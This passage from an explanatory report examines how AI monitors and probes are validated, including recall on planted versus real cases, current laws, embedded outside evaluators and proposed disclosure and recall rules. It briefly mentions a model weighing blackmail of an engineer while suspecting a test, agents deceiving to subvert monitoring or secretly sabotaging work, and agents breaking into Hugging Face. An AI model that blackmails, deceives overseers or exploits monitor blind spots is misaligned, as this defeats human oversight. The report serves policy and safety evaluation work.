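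This supports using the tool for comparisons but doesn't establish the tool's recall. In one scenario, the model had a chance to blackmail an engineer, and it wrote that it suspected it was being tested more often than the tool detected that suspicion. The tool read only 50 of the several thousand tokens in each response, but even its descriptions of tokens next to the written suspicion didn't mention it. If the model hadn't written its suspicion down, the researchers wouldn't have noticed these misses.

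### Incidents and outside testers

Recorded incidents aren't planted, so a few dozen could be enough to show that a probe's score on planted cases doesn't carry over to real ones. Suppose a probe catches 90% of planted cases but only 12 of 30 incidents that its developer kept out of training. Its true recall on incidents like these is probably between about 23% and 59%, well below 90%. OpenAI's replay of past incidents can't show whether this is true of its probes, because OpenAI scored all the layers together.

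It also helps if someone other than the builder runs the test. Apollo's 96% figure went uncorrected until AISI reran the code. AISI's pessimism about lie detectors then looked overstated after Hollinsworth and colleagues tried better probes on its models. Neither error required bad faith, and both corrections depended on the first group releasing its work.

An outside tester could combine the strengths of these experiments by planting behaviours in several ways, checking that each attempt worked, and adding harmless decoys that have unusual behaviours. The developer would fix the probe's threshold before handing over the probe.

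## What developers and regulators require of monitors now, and what each view would change

No law in force requires an AI developer to show that its monitors catch any particular share of harmful behaviour. Existing rules mostly require developers to have a process for managing risk, describe it publicly and report serious incidents. A developer can meet these requirements even if nobody has measured its monitor's recall.

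### Laws and pledges

The European Union's AI Act imposes special duties on providers of general-purpose models that pose "systemic risk", which in practice means the most capable ones. These providers have to evaluate their models (including by adversarial testing), reduce the risks they find, and report serious incidents. The article setting out these duties doesn't mention interpretability or give an error rate for monitors.

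A voluntary code of practice, which companies can follow to show that they comply with the Act, is more specific. Its signatories promise safety measures that withstand adversarial pressure, such as an attempt to remove them by fine-tuning, but the code sets no minimum recall. *How frontier AI companies could implement an internal audit function* (Gomez, Buick and colleagues, 2025) explains that the code's eighth commitment makes a company's board or an equivalent body responsible for assurance that the company's risk management is adequate. The paper defines assurance as evidence-backed statements that controls are effective. A board could therefore insist on a recall figure for every monitor, but the code doesn't require it to do so.

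California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires large developers to publish a safety framework. The framework must describe, among other things, how the company uses third parties to assess whether its safeguards work, and how it manages the risk that a model used internally will get around oversight. The law also requires developers to assess catastrophic risk from internal use and report on it. According to Help Net Security's *What happens to oversight when AI agents write a lab's own code*, researchers at the University of Oxford and the nonprofit SaferAI found no publicly named owner for either job, though companies may have assigned them privately.

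SB 53 comes closest to addressing silent failure where it requires developers to report incidents in which a model deceives them to subvert controls or monitoring, if this materially increases catastrophic risk. Developers must report such an incident within 15 days of discovering it. But if a monitor silently misses the deception and nobody notices it in another way, the 15 days never begin and the authorities don't hear about it.

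New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027 and shortens the reporting deadline to 72 hours, according to *New York RAISE Act* (The Paypers, November 2026). A shorter deadline makes no difference if nobody notices the incident. Illinois's SB 315 might do more, because it is the first state law to require annual independent audits of large frontier developers, starting in 2028, according to *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (Morrison Foerster, July 2026). But if auditors only compare a developer's conduct with its published framework, they can't check a monitor's recall unless the developer promised a specific level of recall in that framework.

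The White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which leading AI companies signed in September 2026, is voluntary. It includes a pledge to work with independent external auditors or evaluators, according to Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026). Reuters reports in *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (December 2026) that six companies have agreed to hire auditors by 31 December, and that minimum standards for internal controls are due by 31 January 2027. It isn't yet clear whether those standards will cover what monitors miss.

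Developers publish some numbers about their monitors, but these can be easy to misread. Help Net Security reports that OpenAI monitors about 99.9% of its internal coding traffic, with reviews arriving about 30 minutes later. The 99.9% figure measures coverage, not how much of the misbehaviour in those sessions the monitor catches.

### Official guidance

No rule sets an error rate, partly because nobody has agreed how to measure one. *Challenges to the Monitoring of Deployed AI Systems* (Rao, Keller and colleagues, 2026), written for the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the American standards agency, reports on three workshops and a review of 87 papers. About 200 outside experts took part, along with specialists from more than ten federal agencies. The report concludes that best practices, validated methods and even a common terminology are still at an early stage.

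One participant complained of "a lack of standards to monitor post-deployment monitoring against". Another said that people ignore the uncertainty in monitoring results, although recording it is extremely important. Participants also wondered whether anyone had assessed the monitoring tools on sale, and what an operator should do after detecting an anomaly. An operator who buys a probe today therefore has no official test for it and no standard way to report its recall.

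Rao and colleagues also list the lack of direct visibility into a model's properties as a gap. They cite a "growing consensus" among researchers that rigorous evaluation requires access to a model's internals. That consensus supports giving evaluators access to activations, but it isn't evidence that a probe will catch what it should. The publication records what practitioners said and isn't binding. The workshops took place in April and May 2025, more than a year before OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, so they don't reflect what developers have learned since.

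Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) has so far chosen to advise developers rather than mandate requirements. Its *Towards technical best practice for frontier AI development* (2026) argues that AI has progressed faster than several of the practices developers use to manage risk. The institute hopes to work out good practice with developers, which could later inform formal standards. Its December primer defines monitorability as how far people can tell, from a system's actions, outputs and other available evidence, what the system is doing and whether it is working as intended. This definition is broad enough to include activations, but it sets no standard for how good a monitor has to be.

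A standard would have to specify who chooses the test cases, because AISI found that a monitor's miss rate depends heavily on how testers generate the attacks. If a standard required 95% recall without specifying the attacks, a developer could make the same monitor pass or fail by choosing different ones.

### Evaluators inside the companies

Outside evaluators could supply some of what the rules leave out. In October 2026 Anthropic began giving a team from METR "employee-like access" to its systems. The company said evaluators should be experts in how evaluations go wrong and hold no equity in the company they evaluate. *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools*, an article in EconoTimes (2026), reports a further condition from Irene Solaiman, policy chief of Hugging Face, that tests should be repeatable. Repeatability matters for monitors because a recall figure is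 weak evidence if nobody else can reproduce it.

METR's first assessment under closer access shows how redaction can limit what the public learns, although it examined how much AI is speeding up research at Anthropic, not whether monitors work. *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) says that METR could freely share its main conclusions about risk, but that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Anthropic said it wanted to remove confidential information that could help other developers move faster. METR had the right to disclose that redactions existed and whether its findings depended on the redacted material.

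Readers of such a report learn the verdict and can tell that something is missing, but they can't check the reasoning. This problem may be easier to solve for a monitor. An evaluator could publish the number of harmful cases tested, the number the monitor missed, the false-positive rate and the model version, without revealing the cases or how the company trains its models.

OpenAI followed in November with *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, which announced agreements with Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce. METR's work is the most relevant to monitor recall. According to *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026), METR will look for misaligned behaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run, including failures that OpenAI's tests and monitors may have missed. METR had already stress-tested OpenAI's monitors and has provisionally agreed with OpenAI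 to assess them again.

Goodfire will use interpretability tools to study the models' internals. It plans to publish some findings, but its main audience is OpenAI's researchers, and Mowshowitz thinks the arrangement looks a lot like contract work. The arrangement may well improve OpenAI's tools, but it is a weaker source of independent evidence about how often those tools fail.

In a six-week pilot, Transluce examines OpenAI's internal alignment evaluations. *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* says that Transluce's staff will have access to at least one internal-only model and to raw written reasoning, but that this isn't comparable to an employee's access. Transluce takes no payment from OpenAI. It may ask for more access, which OpenAI can grant or refuse, and it will report publicly what it asked for and what OpenAI refused. A committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board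 will receive the full findings, but Transluce can't publish results about internal-only models. The public could therefore learn nothing specific about the models that OpenAI's staff and agents use before release.

Critics say OpenAI has not given evaluators the "employee-like access" that Sam Altman, its chief executive, promised in September. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the research group Nightingale, complained in NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) that only two of the four organisations seem able to talk to employees and that none can read the company's internal messages. She argued that employees tell evaluators what they are missing. For example, an engineer might mention that a monitor has been off for a week on a research cluster, which no test of its recall would reveal. OpenAI replied that no standards exist yet for embedded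 evaluations and that it expects to deepen its relationships with the evaluators.

Under a related restriction, Apollo can't publish what it learns from employees unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. Mowshowitz quotes Apollo as saying that if OpenAI refuses to confirm something, Apollo can disclose the refusal and explain how it limits the conclusions. OpenAI may ask Apollo to redact confidential information, but not to redact a finding merely because it is unfavourable.

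### What banks do with models they can't inspect

Bank supervisors have dealt with a similar problem for longer. Banks use statistical models to decide whom to lend to and to estimate how much they might lose, and they often buy these models from vendors who keep the details secret. In 2011 the US Federal Reserve and the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency, which supervises national banks, issued SR 11-7, their guidance on such models.

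Under the guidance, validators were to check whether a model's design was sound, monitor whether it kept working as conditions changed, and compare its predictions with what actually happened (back-testing). They were supposed to be independent of the people who built or used the model. Supervisors expected a bank to review each model at least once a year and to validate material changes. If validators found significant deficiencies, the bank was to stop using the model, or use it only under tight constraints, until it had fixed them.

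All of this still applied when a vendor withheld its code, but the bank was then expected to rely more on comparisons with other models and on sensitivity analysis, which means changing the inputs and observing how the outputs change. AI developers could adopt most of these practices for their monitors without understanding everything inside the monitored model.

Back-testing is the part that doesn't transfer well to AI monitors. When a bank's model wrongly approves a loan, the bank finds out because the borrower eventually stops paying. It never learns which of the people it turned down would have repaid. With a monitor, the developer can check the cases it flags, but its misses, which are the more serious errors, are silent. The developer has to look for them with planted cases and random audits.

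The timing doesn't transfer well either. Gomez and colleagues cite an estimate that frontier developers make a major release about every 110 days, so an annual review would happen about once every three releases. They compare audits of the model, the technical systems around it (including logging and monitoring), and the company's governance. Assurance about the model goes out of date fastest and assurance about governance slowest. A probe belongs partly to the systems around the model, but its weights are fitted to one version of the model. A change to the model is therefore a better guide to when a probe needs checking than a fixed schedule.

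A bank supervisor also has legal powers that Transluce and METR lack. It can penalise a bank for refusing to hand over a validation file, while Transluce can only tell the public if OpenAI refuses a request.

### Three candidate rules

A disclosure rule could satisfy people who want internal monitors as one layer among several. A developer would list every monitor it uses and state where each one runs, what it reads, which other monitors depend on its output, and the date and model version of its last test. Apollo's six monitoring claims could serve as a template. The developer would still decide whether to release the model.

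Full public disclosure could help attackers by showing them which requests a probe misses. According to Help Net Security, the Oxford and SaferAI researchers want companies to avoid this by publishing aggregated or redacted indicators and giving the complete operational data to a designated auditor, such as a national AI safety institute.

Critics who worry about false assurance would want to ban developers from relying on unvalidated monitors. Developers could still run any monitor and investigate its alarms, but they couldn't cite a lack of alarms from an unvalidated monitor as a reason to release a model. An auditor could enforce the ban by checking that the case for release doesn't depend on an unvalidated monitor. The main difficulty is defining "validated". If one successful test by the developer is enough, the ban adds little beyond disclosure, but if validation requires confirmed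 cases of real deception, no deception probe will pass for a long time.

Those who would rely on monitors only after tests with known answers would prefer a measured-recall rule. Suppose $h$ harmful cases reach a monitor, and tests on the current model version show with 95% confidence that its recall is at least $r_L$. The developer may then count on the monitor to catch at least $h \times r_L$ of them, and has to plan for as many as

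$$h(1 - r_L)$$

to get through. Any change to the model would return $r_L$ to zero until somebody repeats the tests. A small test gives a wide margin of error and so a low $r_L$, which gives the developer a reason to test more.

### A fine-tuned model with its old probe

A hypothetical case shows how the rules differ. A developer fine-tunes its model to be better at office work and releases the new version with its existing probe, which looks for requests for help with cyberattacks. The probe caught 90% of these requests on the old version, but nobody has tested it on the new one. Help Net Security describes much the same situation when one model replaces another, and the monitor keeps judging the new model by the old one's behaviour until someone updates it.

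Suppose the new version receives 1,000 harmful requests a month and refuses 700 of them. Only the probe can stop the other 300, and the developer has promised to release the model only if no more than 100 a month get through. Without the developer knowing, fine-tuning has reduced the probe's recall on these requests to 80%, so 60 a month actually get through. Duan found that a loss of this size is typical for harmful-request probes.

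| Rule | What the developer does about the probe | Number it must assume gets through | Release allowed? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Disclosure | Publishes that the last test was on the old version | 30, by its own estimate | Yes |
| Ban on unvalidated reliance | Leaves the probe out of the calculation | 300 | No |
| Measured recall | Tests it on 300 such requests and catches 240 | 72 | Yes |

In the last row the measured recall is 80%, but with 300 cases the developer can be confident only of about 76%, which leaves 24% of 300, or 72. The test must also use only requests that the new version doesn't refuse. If the probe and the refusals tend to work on the same easy requests, a test on all harmful requests would make the probe look more useful than it is.

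Disclosure led to an acceptable release here only by luck. If recall had fallen to 60%, 120 harmful requests a month would have got through, and the published notice would have been the same. Customers and regulators could still have seen from it that the test was old, and one of them might have asked for a new one. Under the measured-recall rule, a test that caught 180 out of 300 would have supported a recall of only about 55%. The developer would have had to plan for about 135 requests a month getting through, so it would have had to repair the probe before release.

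The developer can escape the ban, which looks harsh in this example, by validating the probe on the new version. For misuse, the ban and the measured-recall rule therefore lead to much the same work, but they still treat mediocre monitors differently. If validation required 90% recall, the ban would give a probe with 80% recall no credit, even though the probe would stop 240 of the 300 requests. The measured-recall rule would give it partial credit. This seems fairer for harms that developers can count and tolerate in small numbers, but less suitable where one miss could be a catastrophe.

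Deception makes the choice harder. A developer's case for release might depend on a probe catching an agent that secretly sabotages its work, and the probe might catch nearly every planted saboteur made from the new version. Even if the law specifies "measured recall", someone still has to decide whether recall on planted deception counts. If it does, the measured-recall rule could allow a release based on the kind of evidence that has failed to carry over before. If it doesn't, the developer has no figure to put in the formula, and the rule would block the release, as the ban would.

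Existing law might not apply to this release. SB 53 requires a new transparency report when a developer deploys a "substantially modified" version of a frontier model, and leaves each large developer to explain in its framework how it decides what counts. A developer could reasonably decide that fine-tuning on a few hundred examples doesn't count, yet Bakker and Louizos found that as few as 256 examples could damage a probe. When another company does the fine-tuning, the European Commission's 2025 guidelines suggest that it should take on a provider's duties only if it uses more than a third of the compute that went into training the original. A rule about probes would need its own trigger, probably any change to the weights.

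It should also name who has to act on the result. The Oxford and SaferAI researchers found that published documents name a role that can approve temporary use of a model before an audit is finished, but not one that would withdraw it. When customers fine-tune a model, the natural choice is the company that hosts it, because customers usually can't read the activations or know that a probe exists. A host with 5,000 customer versions would need 1.5 million test requests to run 300 on each. It could automate the misuse tests, since those requests already have labels, but not tests in which a person has to judge what an agent did.

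### Empty compliance and missing monitors

A mandatory monitor could easily become a formality. If a law only required developers to have one, a developer could comply with a probe whose threshold is so high that it almost never raises an alarm. Staff would like the probe because it would rarely interrupt them, and its false-positive rate would be very low.

The Oxford and SaferAI researchers describe how safety margins can shrink without anyone intending it, through decisions that each seem sensible. Exceptions to permissions accumulate, and staff remove monitoring rules that have never flagged anything real. Removing such a rule may be right, but it may have flagged nothing real because it has a blind spot. The researchers worked from companies' public descriptions, so they show how such drift could happen but not how common it is.

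Requiring a recall figure would make a useless monitor harder to hide, but it would also tempt developers to tune their monitors to the test cases. A regulator could have outsiders keep some of those cases secret, but that would cost money and give the developer less control over the release date.

Strict rules, on the other hand, could discourage monitoring. If a law required expensive validation for every monitor in use, a developer could save money by running fewer. In the example above, switching off the 80% probe would let 300 harmful requests a month through instead of 60. It would also leave no record of alarms for investigators who might want one later. Participants in the NIST workshops already listed competitive pressure, cost and administrative burden among the obstacles to monitoring.

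A regulator can avoid most of this by basing the duty to test on what a developer claims about a tool instead of on the tool itself. A developer that used a new probe just to find leads would only have to disclose it. The duty to test would begin when the developer cited the probe's lack of alarms as a reason to release a model or relax another safeguard. The disclosure rule would have to cover every developer, including those that have measured nothing. Otherwise a company that reported 70% recall would look worse than a competitor that reported no figure.

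No government has tried any of these rules on internal monitors, so there is no direct evidence about which danger is greater. Empty compliance seems more immediate, because developers can already meet most of their obligations without knowing what their monitors miss. The internal-control standards due in January could begin to change that without adding much work, by requiring developers to report which model version each monitor was last tested on, how many harmful cases the test included, and how many the monitor missed. Developers would also have to disclose any monitor they had never tested this way.
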